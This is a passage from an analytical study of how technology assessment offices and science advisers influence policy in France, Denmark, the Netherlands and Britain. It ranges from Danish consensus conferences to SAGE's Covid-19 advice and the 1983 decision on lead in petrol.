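The French entry shows how unreliable the offices' own descriptions can be. It lists conferences, contacts with scientific academies and seats on various boards, in nearly the same words as the office's entry in the 2012 survey. It does not mention the Bataille law, for which there is better evidence than for almost anything else in the table. Elsewhere the same office claims too much. EPTA's *Problems arising from the treatment of industrial wastes* calls a 1992 law on waste disposal "a direct result" of some of its conclusions,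 but does not say who else wanted the law.

### Should advice go to ministers instead?

In most European countries the government controls a majority in parliament and writes most of the bills that pass. This suggests that an expert who wants to change policy should advise the minister, since legislators will mostly vote as their party asks. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez found some support for this, as closer ties between technology assessment offices and members of parliament did not seem to produce more legislation.

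The French case also supports the view that an office's influence depends on allies in government. Bataille's report led to a law because a prime minister in trouble had wanted the report and his government then drafted the bill. When the office later challenged the industry's control of the money, it had no ally in government and lost.

The defenders' best reply is that ministers also read what parliament publishes and sometimes need advice from a body they do not control. Rocard's government had its own experts on nuclear waste, but the protesters no longer trusted them. Parliament could hold hearings that both sides would attend. It could also keep a policy going after an election, which a minister's private adviser could hardly have done. Reflets de la physique's *Managing radioactive waste* notes that the National Assembly passed the 1991 law unanimously under a left-wing government,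 and that later governments and majorities of both left and right continued the policy.

The reply works for problems that the government is stuck on or that will outlast several governments. The objection is mostly right for an ordinary bill that ministers have already settled, where an office can at most help members find the bill's faults.

However, party control cannot be the whole explanation. The European Parliament has no governing majority like those in national parliaments, and its members regularly rewrite the Commission's proposals. If a disciplined majority were the main obstacle, STOA's influence should be the easiest of the four to find. But its influence on the AI Act is very hard to find because so many other people were advising the same members.

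## Independent institutes and citizen panels in Denmark and the Netherlands

The Danish and Dutch technology assessment institutes, which are outside parliament, are also charged with encouraging public debate. This could give them another way to influence policy, because an informed public can press politicians who would ignore a report. Denmark's best-known method was the consensus conference, in which a small group of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote a verdict on a technology.

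### The Danish Board of Technology

In the 1970s and 1980s Danes argued over nuclear power, biotechnology and computers at work, and some workers went on strike against new machinery. In 1985 an opposition majority in parliament created the Danish Board of Technology. Its main sponsors came from the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party. One of them, Steen Gade, recalled in *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) that the American office and plans in the Netherlands had inspired them. The book compares such institutes and was written for PACITA, an EU-funded project that ran from 2011 to 2015.

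A 1995 law, reprinted in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), gave the Danish Board of Technology full control of its agenda. Parliament and the government could only suggest subjects, and members of parliament could not sit on its governing body. The research minister chose the chair and three of the other ten governors, while unions, employers, local authorities and similar organisations nominated the rest. Each year the board picked four to seven subjects from 50 to 200 suggestions. It had a state grant of about 10 million kroner (1.4 million euros) and earned roughly the same amount from outside projects.

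The board therefore had the freedom that Russell Peterson had wanted for the American office, but no committee was waiting for much of its work. Its director, Lars Klüver, accepted this and did not want every project judged by its relevance to parliament. The board could approach legislators without going through a minister, but the legislators had no duty to respond.

### How a consensus conference works

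American medical experts had used "consensus development conferences" since 1977 to assess new treatments. The Danish board first tried the format in 1987, with lay people instead of experts on the panel. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes the standard procedure.

The organisers invite people at random and choose 10 to 25 of them, balancing the group by characteristics such as sex. Panel members should have no special knowledge of the subject and no close ties to the interest groups involved. An outside advisory committee oversees the selection, the briefing papers and the list of possible speakers.

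The panel then spends two weekends preparing. A neutral facilitator helps members learn about the subject and get used to working together. The members write the questions the conference will address and choose which experts and interest groups on the list they want to hear.

The conference lasts about four days and is often held in a parliament building. For the first two days, the speakers answer the panel's questions before an audience, and the panel withdraws at intervals to discuss what remains unclear. The panel spends the last two days writing a report with recommendations, which it presents in public to decision-makers. At some conferences the speakers may reply, and the panel can then revise its text. According to the Danish board's own description, reposted in The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, the board passed the final document to members of parliament.

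Hendriks estimates that a conference costs between $70,000 and $200,000, far less than a typical study by the American office. The organisers have less control over the verdict because the citizens write the questions, although the organisers still draw up the list of speakers. A panel can be diverse but is too small to be statistically representative of a country, so a legislator who disagrees with its verdict can reasonably reply that other citizens might have reached a different one.

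### Did the 1987 conference change research funding?

The first conference dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards the Danish parliament decided not to fund work on animal gene technology in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament decided against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark kept that policy.

Admirers of the conferences have made strong claims on this basis. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*, part of a British course on public dialogue, says that Danish conferences had "unequivocal effects on policy making" and cites the panels on irradiation and genetic modification. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that the conferences had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions".

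Horst and Irwin (2010), both at Copenhagen Business School, quote Giddens in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* and disagree with him. They found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into Danish policy. Hendriks takes a middle position, writing that some conferences led to new or amended laws while others had little or no direct effect. Hendriks also notes that Danish legislators don't have to consider the citizens' recommendations, contrary to a common belief.

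It is plausible but unproven that the 1987 panel changed policy. Parliament made a specific decision on the panel's subject soon after it reported, which is better evidence than a general shift in opinion. But the parties that had created the board two years earlier had also helped to keep nuclear power out of Denmark. They may have been ready to refuse money for animal gene technology anyway, in which case they used the panel's verdict strategically. Budget proposals from before the conference and testimony from members who changed their minds would help to settle this. Even if the panels did change policy in both famous cases, two successes would be a modest record, because Denmark had held conferences on at least 22 subjects by 2005.

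For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Simon Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post and interviewed some of them in depth. He also used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public knew about the conferences. These methods can show whether the conferences reached their audiences, but members' own accounts are weaker evidence of what changed a vote. Joss cautiously concluded that citizen participation should help elected institutions assess technology rather than replace their judgement, and that it works better in a country with a strong and articulate civil society.

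By 2005, organisers in 16 countries had held at least 50 consensus conferences, but Hendriks found little evidence that those outside Denmark had changed policy. Museums, universities and campaign groups ran many of them without a link to parliament, and some took place after the government had already decided. Several did start a public debate or support reforms already under way. Organisers could easily copy the Danish method but not the board's regular contact with legislators.

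Horst and Irwin argue that the conferences should not be judged only by their effect on policy. They trace the conferences to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who taught that ordinary people understand the common good in ways that scholars do not. On this view, a conference matters because it puts a Danish ideal of democracy into practice. This ideal may well explain why Denmark invented the method. But the conferences would have this value even if no legislator read a verdict, so the argument is not evidence that they influenced policy.

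### How the board lost its grant

The board's roots in this tradition did not protect it from political attack. In January 2002 the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" that he said threatened free popular debate. His government then included the board on a published list of advisory bodies to close, even though the board was famous for letting lay people question experts. Parliament saved it but cut its budget substantially.

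Legislators were also asking less of the board. Its most direct tool was the parliamentary hearing, a one-day meeting of politicians and experts that often took place between two readings of a bill. Ganzevles and van Est report that requests for hearings fell sharply in the five years before 2012. They blame the hardening division between left and right, which made parties less interested in advice that might help them find common ground. The board had also moved away from its most famous method, the consensus conference. When Horst and Irwin wrote their article, it had last held one in 2005 and had no plans for another.

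On 15 November 2011 all the main Danish parties agreed to increase a reserve fund for research by 300 million kroner, to 986 million. They paid for part of the increase by ending the board's grant. Members of the three parties then in government had founded the board.

The research minister, Morten Østergaard, consulted the public on a bill to abolish it. According to Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Kommenteret høringsoversigt til forslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the ministry's summary of the consultation, 106 replies arrived by the deadline and most of them opposed the bill. One of the few in favour came from CO-industri, a federation of industrial unions, which welcomed the money for research. The summary also gives the minister's answers:

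| Defenders' argument | Minister's answer |
|---|---|
| The board attracts EU grants and unpaid expert help worth more than the saving | EU grants usually require matching money and cannot cover the board's running costs |
| Denmark would lose skills that took 25 years to build | Others, including private organisations, can continue the work if there is demand for it |
| Parliament should wait for an international evaluation | An evaluation would not produce any more money for research |
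| Other countries are copying the Danish model | This is true, and the decision implies no criticism of the board |

The minister's explanation is believable but incomplete. Every party supported the deal, so the charge of political bias that hurt the American office cannot explain the closure. The need for money explains why the parties were looking for savings, but not why they chose to close the board. Its grant came to only about 3 percent of the increase in the research fund, and the parties could have found that much elsewhere. The defenders were also right that nobody had weighed what the board was worth.

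Bütschi and Almeida (2016), in *Technology Assessment for Parliaments*, a chapter in a book from the PACITA project, suggest that legislators often do not notice such institutes, and that this is why both the Danish board and the American office closed. They quote Ulla Burchardt, who chaired the German parliament's technology assessment committee, as saying that the work brings members no recognition at the next election. Klüver was one of the book's editors, and this explanation reflects better on the board than saying that politicians knew it but did not value it enough.

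Events after the deal support the less flattering explanation. Three days later EPTA (2011) sent an open letter for every member of parliament. *Nature* then published a critical editorial, which Folketinget, the Danish parliament, recorded in its list of protests. By April 2012 legislators almost certainly knew about the board. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the responsible committee praised the board's independence and fresh thinking but recommended the abolition bill without changes.

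The protests won a compromise. In June 2012 a private non-profit foundation took over the board's work, with about 1 million euros from the state to cover transition costs and expected early losses. Østergaard refused to go further. In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), he told the committee that the foundation would have to compete for work on ordinary market terms, and in another answer he wrote that a fixed state grant would contradict the purpose of the closure.

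Politicians cannot abolish the foundation, so in that sense it is more independent than the board was. But it needs paying customers for most of its work, and this gives them much of the control over its agenda that the 1995 law had given the board. Its link with parliament also weakened. EPTA described closer contact with individual committees as very important for the foundation's work in 2013 and 2014.

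### The Rathenau Institute and the PACITA comparison

The Dutch parliamentary institute also dates from the 1980s. It began as NOTA, later became the Rathenau Institute, and is still operating. It chooses much of its own agenda, as the Danish board did, so control of the agenda cannot by itself explain why the Dutch institute lasted.

Ganzevles and van Est offer a possible explanation, though both worked at the Rathenau Institute and had reason to present it well. They grouped institutes by which parts of society take a significant part in their work:

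| Main participants | Examples |
|---|---|
| Parliament | Finland, France, Greece, Italy |
| Parliament and scientists | Germany, the UK, the European Parliament, Catalonia, the former American office |
| Parliament, scientists and society | Flanders until 2012, Denmark since 2012 |
| Scientists and government | Austria |
| Parliament, government, scientists and society | The Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, GAO in the United States |

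The Dutch institute is in the broadest group. In the 1990s it moved from research towards projects that involved interested groups, then put more effort into communication, and in 2004 it added a department that studies the Dutch science system. An institute that is useful to ministries and scientists as well as legislators probably has more defenders when someone proposes a cut. The Flemish institute, which had no comparable government involvement, closed in 2012.

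These cases are too few to establish the point, and the old Danish board counts against it. The board advised both the government and parliament, and a minister appointed its governors, but it still lost its grant. The grouping is also based on who takes part in an institute's work and doesn't show whether the work changes policy. The comparison represents the Rathenau Institute with a project on the global trade in human body material, which produced a book and a television documentary. Any effect of such work on policy is probably conceptual.

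### Why such institutes spread slowly

PACITA also tried to help countries with little experience of technology assessment start their own institutes. The Danish board coordinated the project, and its partners included organisations from Bulgaria, Ireland, Lithuania and Portugal. PACITA brought legislators and officials from across Europe to debates in Copenhagen and Lisbon, where they warmly praised technology assessment but also raised the familiar problem that studies take too long for urgent questions.

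Bütschi and Almeida report that growth in the newer countries was often slow. In their view, policymakers did want technology assessment, but it was not a formal part of decision-making and could look like an unnecessary obstacle to quick action. They seem to overestimate policymakers' interest, since the legislators who came to the debates were probably among the most sympathetic, and praising an idea is much easier than funding an institute. They mainly recommend explaining the work better and involving legislators in it. Involvement may help, but the Danish committee understood the board's work well enough to praise it and still voted to close it.

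Ganzevles and van Est admit that technology assessment has been hard to sell, although many people like the principle. They think public controversy over a technology gives supporters of assessment their best opportunity, which matches how the Danish board began. Bütschi and Almeida note that such controversies seem to have become less intense since the 1970s and 1980s, so PACITA was trying to spread these institutes when politicians felt less pressure to create them.

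## British science advice to ministers: the chief scientist, Foresight and emergencies

Britain is a good place to test whether advisers inside the government have more influence than those who work for parliament. Its ministers have a large system of science advisers, separate from POST, which advises parliament.

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser is the most senior scientific adviser in the British government. The holder has the same rank as the civil servants who run departments and gives scientific advice to the prime minister and cabinet, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the public inquiry into Covid-19. Most departments also employ their own chief scientific adviser. The Government Office for Science supports the chief scientist, promotes horizon scanning and runs Foresight, a programme of long-term studies. In 2002 David King, then chief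 scientist, replaced Foresight's earlier seminars with large research projects that each took about two years.

In an emergency, COBR, the committee that directs the government's response, can activate the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE has no permanent members. The chief scientist invites experts who suit the emergency, and most of them work unpaid. In a health emergency, England's Chief Medical Officer co-chairs the meetings. Departments send observers, who may ask questions but do not join the debate. The group summarises what the evidence supports, and how certain it is, in a consensus statement that the chief scientist takes to ministers.

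Unlike some of Britain's standing advisory bodies, neither the chief scientist nor SAGE has a legal right to an answer from the government.

### The 2004 study of future flooding

The first of the new Foresight projects dealt with flooding. King asked about 60 experts how the risk might change over the next 100 years and what the government and companies could do about it. The project cost about £1 million. Its summary, the Office of Science and Technology's *Foresight Future Flooding*, sets out four scenarios that differ in what people value and in whether power moves to international institutions. Each scenario is matched to a level of greenhouse gas emissions.

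| Scenario | Main values | Where power lies | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Markets | Consumerist | International institutions | High |
| National Enterprise | Consumerist | National and local bodies | Medium-high |
| Local Stewardship | Community | National and local bodies | Medium-low |
| Global Sustainability | Community | International institutions | Low |

The researchers first worked out what would happen if the government never changed its flood policies or budget. At the time, floods caused an average of £1.4 billion of damage a year. By the 2080s, annual damage would rise in every scenario, by less than £1 billion in Local Stewardship and by around £27 billion in World Markets. The number of people at high risk from rivers and the sea would rise from 1.6 million to between 2.3 million and 3.6 million.

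The £27 billion is an estimate of what inaction would cost rather than a forecast, since no government would keep the same flood budget for 80 years while damage grew many times over. The figure is high partly because people in the World Markets scenario are wealthier and own more property that floods could damage. As a share of national income, damage would be worst in the National Enterprise scenario, where the climate changes a good deal but the economy grows slowly.

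Some readers later complained that climate and society changed together in the scenarios, which made it hard to tell which caused the damage. The researchers separated the two in one case by rerunning the World Markets scenario with low emissions. River and coastal damage fell from about £21 billion a year to about £15 billion.

They then tested combinations of responses, including stronger defences, water storage upstream, flood warnings and limits on building in flood plains. In the worst scenario, these cut river and coastal damage from about £20 billion a year to about £2 billion. The engineering would cost between £22 billion and £75 billion by the 2080s, depending on the scenario. In the Global Sustainability scenario, it would cost £52 billion if used alone and £22 billion if the government also used other measures. The researchers could not estimate the cost of those other measures,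 so the real saving would be less than £30 billion.

### How much the flooding study changed

Elliot Morley, the minister responsible for floods, welcomed the study. A 2004 action plan from Foresight listed an owner and a timetable for each task departments had promised. In 2005 the environment department, Defra, set out a new flood strategy for England, *Making Space for Water*, which adopted the idea of combining many kinds of response. Under new planning rules, known as PPS25, councils were to consider flood risk at every stage and steer building away from the most dangerous areas.

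In 2007 the Treasury announced that spending on floods and coastal erosion would rise from £600 million a year to £800 million by 2010–11. The Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011) calls this the study's most striking effect and states that the Treasury "directly attributed" the increase to the study. That overstates what the Treasury wrote, which cited the study's warning about climate change and added that spending would rise "in line with this". England had also suffered severe floods that summer, which would have pushed any government to spend more. Two of the review's four authors had helped to lead the study.

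A team from the London School of Economics was more independent, although Foresight paid for its work. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, interviewed 50 people about eight projects. They found that only the flooding study and one on obesity had major effects across most sectors. They also checked what researchers told them. One researcher said the transport department had used another project's scenarios in its business planning, but the team could find nobody there to confirm it.

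Officials confirmed the researchers' account of the flooding study. Three or four, without prompting, named the scale of spending as an idea that the 2005 strategy took from the study. One official put the study's importance at "30 to 40 per cent", which is only an impression but fits the other evidence. Defra and the Environment Agency had been modelling flood risk since 2001, and the study reused much of their data and methods. No interviewee thought that Foresight alone had won the extra money.

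The most modest assessment of the study's influence comes largely from people who had worked on it. In *From flood science to flood policy*, Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues (2013) concluded that the study "did not create policy change" but made changes already under way easier to justify. Penning-Rowsell and Evans had also worked on the official review, which used the same survey of 23 experts and organisations. Their later conclusion is more convincing because it gives their own work less credit.

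They are also frank about why officials liked the study. King promoted it across the government, and people still remembered the floods of 2000. No powerful group stood to lose, since a larger flood budget suited engineers, researchers and agencies. Almost every flood researcher in Britain had joined the project, so few outsiders were left to criticise it. Defra had also ruled out policy recommendations from the start, telling the team in effect "we do policy; you do research". Penning-Rowsell and colleagues think officials would have ignored a study that argued for particular policies.

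This caution had a drawback. One person interviewed by Dunleavy and colleagues said that the spending results were "deliberately confusing", so as not to alarm the Treasury. The gains were also insecure. The Treasury turned down a permanent yearly increase, and by 2010 the government was cutting flood spending despite the study's estimates of what the country needed.

Even so, the study is a good example of direct use. It probably made the new strategy more thorough and the budget larger than they would otherwise have been. But its main client already wanted to move in that direction, so it is a poor guide to what happens when ministers dislike the advice.

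### The dismissal of David Nutt

In 2009 David Nutt chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a committee of outside experts that advises the Home Office. British law sorts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for class A. The government had moved cannabis down to class C in 2004. In early 2009 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it back to class B against the council's advice and said she was responding to police pressure.

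Nutt continued to object. In a lecture at King's College London, he said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He also accused ministers of "devaluing and distorting" the evidence. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October 2009. In a letter, Johnson wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy" and had lost confidence in Nutt (Harkness, 2009, *Scientific Advice?*).

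Johnson had a reasonable point. Gossop and Hall (2009) pointed out in *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers* that ministers have no obligation to accept expert advice. The class of a drug depends partly on how much weight to give to deterrence, policing and public opinion, and science cannot settle that. A minister may also be less willing to listen to an adviser who has campaigned against an earlier decision.

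Nutt's defenders replied that he had been talking about evidence, and that the government's own chief scientist, then John Beddington, agreed with him. Beddington accepted that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco and called the evidence "absolutely clear cut", as the World Socialist Web Site (2009) reported. In Times Higher Education's *Reefer madness*, a former chair of the Food Standards Agency wrote that by Johnson's standard he should have lost that job a dozen times.

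Nutt's defenders have the better case. He did stray from the harm drugs cause into how the law should treat them, but a public lecture by an academic is a mild form of dissent. By dismissing him for it, Johnson gave other advisers a reason to keep quiet about evidence ministers disliked.

The affair did not change the policy, since cannabis stayed in class B. But two members of the council resigned within a week, according to Corbyn (2009) in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, and the number later reached five. The science minister, Lord Drayson, complained that Johnson had not consulted him.

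In December 2009 Drayson published draft principles on how ministers and advisers should treat each other. According to the Media Awareness Project's *Science Advisers Given Right To Dissent*, the draft said that advisers could speak freely about their subject even when they disagreed with government policy, and that ministers should not interfere with their work. But it also asked both sides to "work together to reach a shared position" and not to undermine mutual trust. Toke of the Town's *‘Cannabis Casualty’?* (2010) reported that many scientists took this as an attempt to silence them. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government 2009* (2009) had asked for something stronger, a code of conduct for ministers.

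The final 2010 version of the principles dropped the words about a shared position but kept the clause on trust. Nutt objected, in a comment to the Science Media Centre, that ministers cannot impose trust "by ministerial decree". The principles protect an adviser's right to disagree in public, but under the clause a minister can still dismiss an adviser for damaging trust, which is close to the reason Johnson gave for dismissing Nutt.

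### A pandemic that planners had not prepared for

Covid-19 was a much larger test of the system. The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, reported in July 2024 on how well the UK had prepared and in November 2025 on how its governments made decisions. The evidence shows three separate failures: planners had not prepared for the kind of pandemic that came, ministers rejected a clear warning in September 2020, and advisers often had to answer questions that ministers had framed too narrowly. Better foresight would have helped mainly with the planning.

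British planners expected an influenza pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and mostly covered how to cope with a large number of cases, with little on how to stop the disease from spreading. Health officials knew that other viruses were a danger, and in 2016 they had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is also a coronavirus. The government was unprepared partly because planners did not imagine a different kind of pandemic and partly because officials did not follow up on the rehearsal.

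As a result, the UK had no system that could quickly test large numbers of people and trace their contacts. In its closing submission to the inquiry, the Government Office for Science (2024) contrasted this with South Korea, which pursued testing and tracing early and vigorously. Hallett concluded in 2024 that the UK "was ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency" of any kind, and she repeated this in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* statement.

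### The advice of March 2020

SAGE held its first meeting on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020. Until mid-March the plan was to use restrictions short of a lockdown to produce a manageable wave of infections that would last through the summer. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientist at the time, told the inquiry that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the epidemic so precisely. The BBC reported that leading advisers also admitted they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading.

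The lockdown began on 23 March. The Independent's *Covid inquiry latest* (2025) reports the inquiry's finding that about 23,000 fewer people would have died if it had begun a week earlier. That number is a model estimate, less certain than it looks. But infections were doubling every few days, so many people must have died because of the delay.

Who was to blame is disputed. The BBC reported that Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, accused the inquiry of rewriting history and said that the experts "advised us to do almost nothing". Hallett found that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). The Government Office for Science warned against judging the early advice with hindsight. It argued that better data would have produced better advice, and cited the improvement during 2020 as proof.

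That argument is largely right, because with so few tests nobody could see how far the virus had spread. It also suits the advisers, since it shifts the blame to whoever failed to pay for testing before 2020. But it does not excuse all of the advice. Vallance's admission concerns a mistake of judgement as well as a lack of data, and on this point Cummings is partly right. Ministers could also have asked what they would do if the scientists were wrong.

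### The short lockdown that ministers declined

By September 2020 the data were much better and the advice was clear. Infections were rising again, and scientists wanted a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring them down before they got out of control. They proposed this to Boris Johnson at a meeting on 20 September, and SAGE recommended a package of measures the next day. Angela McLean, who became chief scientist in 2023, told the inquiry that she did not remember Johnson saying anything in response. She called that month the "worst moment of the pandemic", according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

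The government relied on weaker measures, such as the "rule of six", which limited the size of gatherings. SAGE had warned that these measures were unlikely to work. On 5 November England went into a second national lockdown, which lasted four weeks.

The inquiry found that Johnson repeatedly changed his mind throughout September and October. There are good reasons for a prime minister to reject a circuit breaker and choose a different plan, but Johnson did not settle on one. Lockdowns put people out of work and disrupt schooling, and a short one mainly delays infections. Wales imposed a lockdown of about two weeks on 23 October, and infections there fell but soon rose again.

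Hallett accepts that ministers must weigh other factors and need not always follow scientific advice. In the findings that East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces, she adds that the reasons for rejecting it, and the implications of doing so, "must be clearly understood". Ministers had received the warning in time from the people responsible for giving it, so a horizon scan could not have prevented this failure.

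### Questions that ministers did not ask

SAGE answers questions from ministers and officials and keeps to scientific matters. It does not weigh infections against jobs or recommend a policy. This protects its credibility, but it also means a badly framed question can produce sound advice of little use. The inquiry criticised the government for not giving SAGE clear objectives.

Behavioural science shows how narrowly officials could define the task. When the government set up a SAGE subgroup on behaviour in February 2020, officials left out communications, which the subgroup's predecessor had covered, because they regarded it as the government's own job. Hallett thinks they confused writing public messages, which was the government's job, with the science of how people respond to them, which SAGE should have covered. Behavioural teams in the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street were also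 giving advice, and it became unclear who was accountable for some of the advice, including the idea of "behavioural fatigue", that people would soon tire of restrictions.

In March 2020, new groups of ministers took over parts of the Covid response, and Vallance found it "less clear" how SAGE's advice reached them. He thought this improved after May, when the government replaced the groups with two committees and a central taskforce, whose staff learned to "ask better questions".

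Ministers could still make decisions without asking their scientific advisers. In August 2020 the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals through the Eat Out to Help Out scheme without first consulting Vallance or Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, about its effect on infections.

If SAGE's remit were widened to include economics, an obvious remedy, the group could balance deaths against jobs itself and leave ministers with little to do except agree. Hallett recommended keeping that balancing in the government. She wants a central taskforce in each of the four nations to commission different kinds of advice and combine them for ministers, who would then decide. The taskforces would help only if ministers also said clearly what they were trying to achieve.

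### "Following the science"

In the first months of the pandemic, ministers often said they were "following the science". Critics argue that this phrase made it unclear who was responsible for decisions. Scientists could estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but they could not say whether this was worth the lost education. By presenting such decisions as scientific, ministers could avoid defending their own choices and leave scientists to take the blame if things went wrong.

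The advisers largely agree with this criticism. In its submission, the Government Office for Science called the phrase "unhelpful" to the extent that it hid the difference between advising and deciding. It also rejected the claim that SAGE's consensus statements suppressed dissent, saying they were meant to explain what was uncertain and why. Its main answer is for the government to publish SAGE's papers and minutes, so that anyone can compare the advice with the decision.

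This reply is right about who was responsible, but a consensus statement gives ministers a single scientific view that they can claim to follow, even if it is full of caveats. The government did not begin regularly publishing SAGE's advice until 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began. Until then, the public had little way to check what ministers meant by "the science".

Some of the public anger was directed at the advisers. In a press survey of members of SAGE and related groups in late 2021, three quarters reported significant abuse, ranging from online attacks to death threats.

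### What the government changed after the inquiry

The government replied to the inquiry's first report in January 2025. It declined to create an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, which Hallett had called the "most important" of her ten recommendations, according to Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In its reply to the second report in March 2026, the UK Government (2026) "broadly agrees" with the 19 recommendations. Four of them concern scientific advice:

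| Recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| Invite the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments to SAGE from the start of an emergency | Done |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | A register exists; officials will explore open calls |
| Publish technical advice and minutes routinely, as early as possible | SAGE papers to appear "as and when appropriate" |
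| Give advisers standard terms, with pay and security support | Terms to be reviewed by 2027, with guidance on compensating employers |

On the same day, the government published a £1 billion pandemic strategy. According to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*, it includes better surveillance and the ability to roll out testing to the whole population. If the funding continues, this should fix the weakness that most harmed the early advice.

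The government was less willing to make a firm promise to publish advice, which would limit what ministers could do. It argued that releasing advice early might cause harm in a new kind of emergency, and that the government of the day should weigh the risks. This discretion is reasonable for some threats, such as a terrorist attack, but it would also let ministers withhold advice they had just rejected.

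None of these four recommendations would require a minister who rejects SAGE's advice to explain why in public. Hallett insisted that the reasons must be clear, but did not propose requiring ministers to give them. A future prime minister could therefore reject another circuit breaker without having to reply to SAGE.

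## British standing bodies that government must answer

Two British advisory bodies could not order anyone to act, but had a stronger position than SAGE or David Nutt's drugs council. Governments customarily replied in public to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which operated from 1970 to 2011. The law requires them to reply to the Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008.

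### A commission that chose its own subjects

Harold Wilson's government set up the Royal Commission when public concern about pollution was rising. Its remit included "the future possibilities of danger to the environment". It had a small staff and, by 2006, 14 part-time members from the natural and social sciences, some of whom also knew industry or farming. The members nearly always chose their own subjects. Ministers had chosen one only three times in 36 years, according to Lawton, Owens and Eddy (2006) in *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*.

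Unlike the American Office of Technology Assessment, the commission made recommendations. According to the same article, governments normally published a detailed reply within a year and had failed to answer only two reports, on transport in 1994 and on aviation in 2002. Both dealt with how much people drive and fly, which governments of any party find hard to restrain, so the custom failed where a reply would have been most awkward.

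The main study of the commission is by Susan Owens, a Cambridge geographer who used interviews, archives and documents. She also drew on her time as a member from 1998 to 2008, and the commission helped pay for the research, according to Newnham College's *Susan Owens*. In *Experts and the Environment* (Owens, 2012), she described the commission's influence as a continuum of effects. She credited this influence to the commission's mix of experts, independence, contacts and long life.

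Owens developed the argument in the 2015 book *Knowledge, Policy and Expertise*. Some reports were "direct hits", while others worked by "slowly changing the frame" in which officials saw a problem. Fisher reviewed the book in *The Enigma of Expertise* and found nothing in it that read like an insider's defence. Owens also covers advice that governments ignored, which makes the account more credible.

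Integrated pollution control is an example of advice adopted years later. In 1976 the commission proposed regulating a factory's releases to air, water and land together, because a firm barred from sending waste up a chimney might put it in a river instead. The government at the time found this too radical, but Parliament introduced such a system in 1990. This looks like conceptual use, although many other people could have argued for the same thing in those 14 years. A 2002 report that applied similar thinking to land-use planning attracted little interest, and Owens remarks that "integrated spatial strategies did not make for compelling headlines".

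### Lead in petrol, 1983

In 1981 the government decided to cut the limit on lead in petrol from 0.4 to 0.15 grams per litre by the end of 1985, but not to remove lead entirely. That year the commission asked a wide range of organisations which kinds of pollution worried them most. Lead was a prominent answer, so the commission reported on it separately and early.

*Lead in the Environment* came out on 18 April 1983. Signs of lead poisoning occasionally appear at about 50 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood, and the average person in Britain had about a quarter of that. The commission knew of no other toxin so widespread at levels so close to the point of visible harm. It argued that a wider safety margin would be prudent and that all new cars should run on lead-free petrol by 1990 at the latest, though it did not claim to have proved that typical levels hurt children.

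Hansard (1983), the official record of debates, shows that the environment secretary, Tom King, accepted the recommendation in the House of Commons the same day. A New Zealand newspaper report, *Britain bans petrol lead to protect children, but N.Z. not following suit*, put the delay at less than an hour. Labour's Gerald Kaufman called the decision a U-turn. King presented it as the next step in his existing policy, which the commission had endorsed as an intermediate stage.

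Ministers must have decided before publication, because they do not change a national fuel policy in an hour. Reading the report in draft may have persuaded them, but they also had other reasons to act. The campaign group CLEAR had been pressing for a ban, and Labour had asked for one in 1981. American drivers had been able to buy unleaded petrol since the 1970s, and German carmakers were asking their own government to go lead-free. King said that attitudes had "changed markedly" in two years, partly because the expected cost of extra refining had fallen. In a later account of British policy on lead, Stroud also stresses pressure from civil society.

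The commission probably did what the campaigners could not by giving King an independent authority to cite for a policy he had rejected when the opposition proposed it, and by disputing the industry's claim that the change would have to wait until 1992. Eldon Griffiths, a Conservative who had failed to overcome the oil and car companies when he worked on clean air, congratulated King on succeeding. This is good evidence of direct use of the commission's advice, though cabinet papers would be needed to show how far the decision had already gone.

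After the government accepted the recommendation, it still had to persuade other member states to change European law, which did not let a country set a limit below 0.15 grams of lead per litre of petrol. Drivers began switching to unleaded petrol only in 1987, and leaded petrol stayed on sale until 2000, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium.

### Genetically modified organisms, 1989

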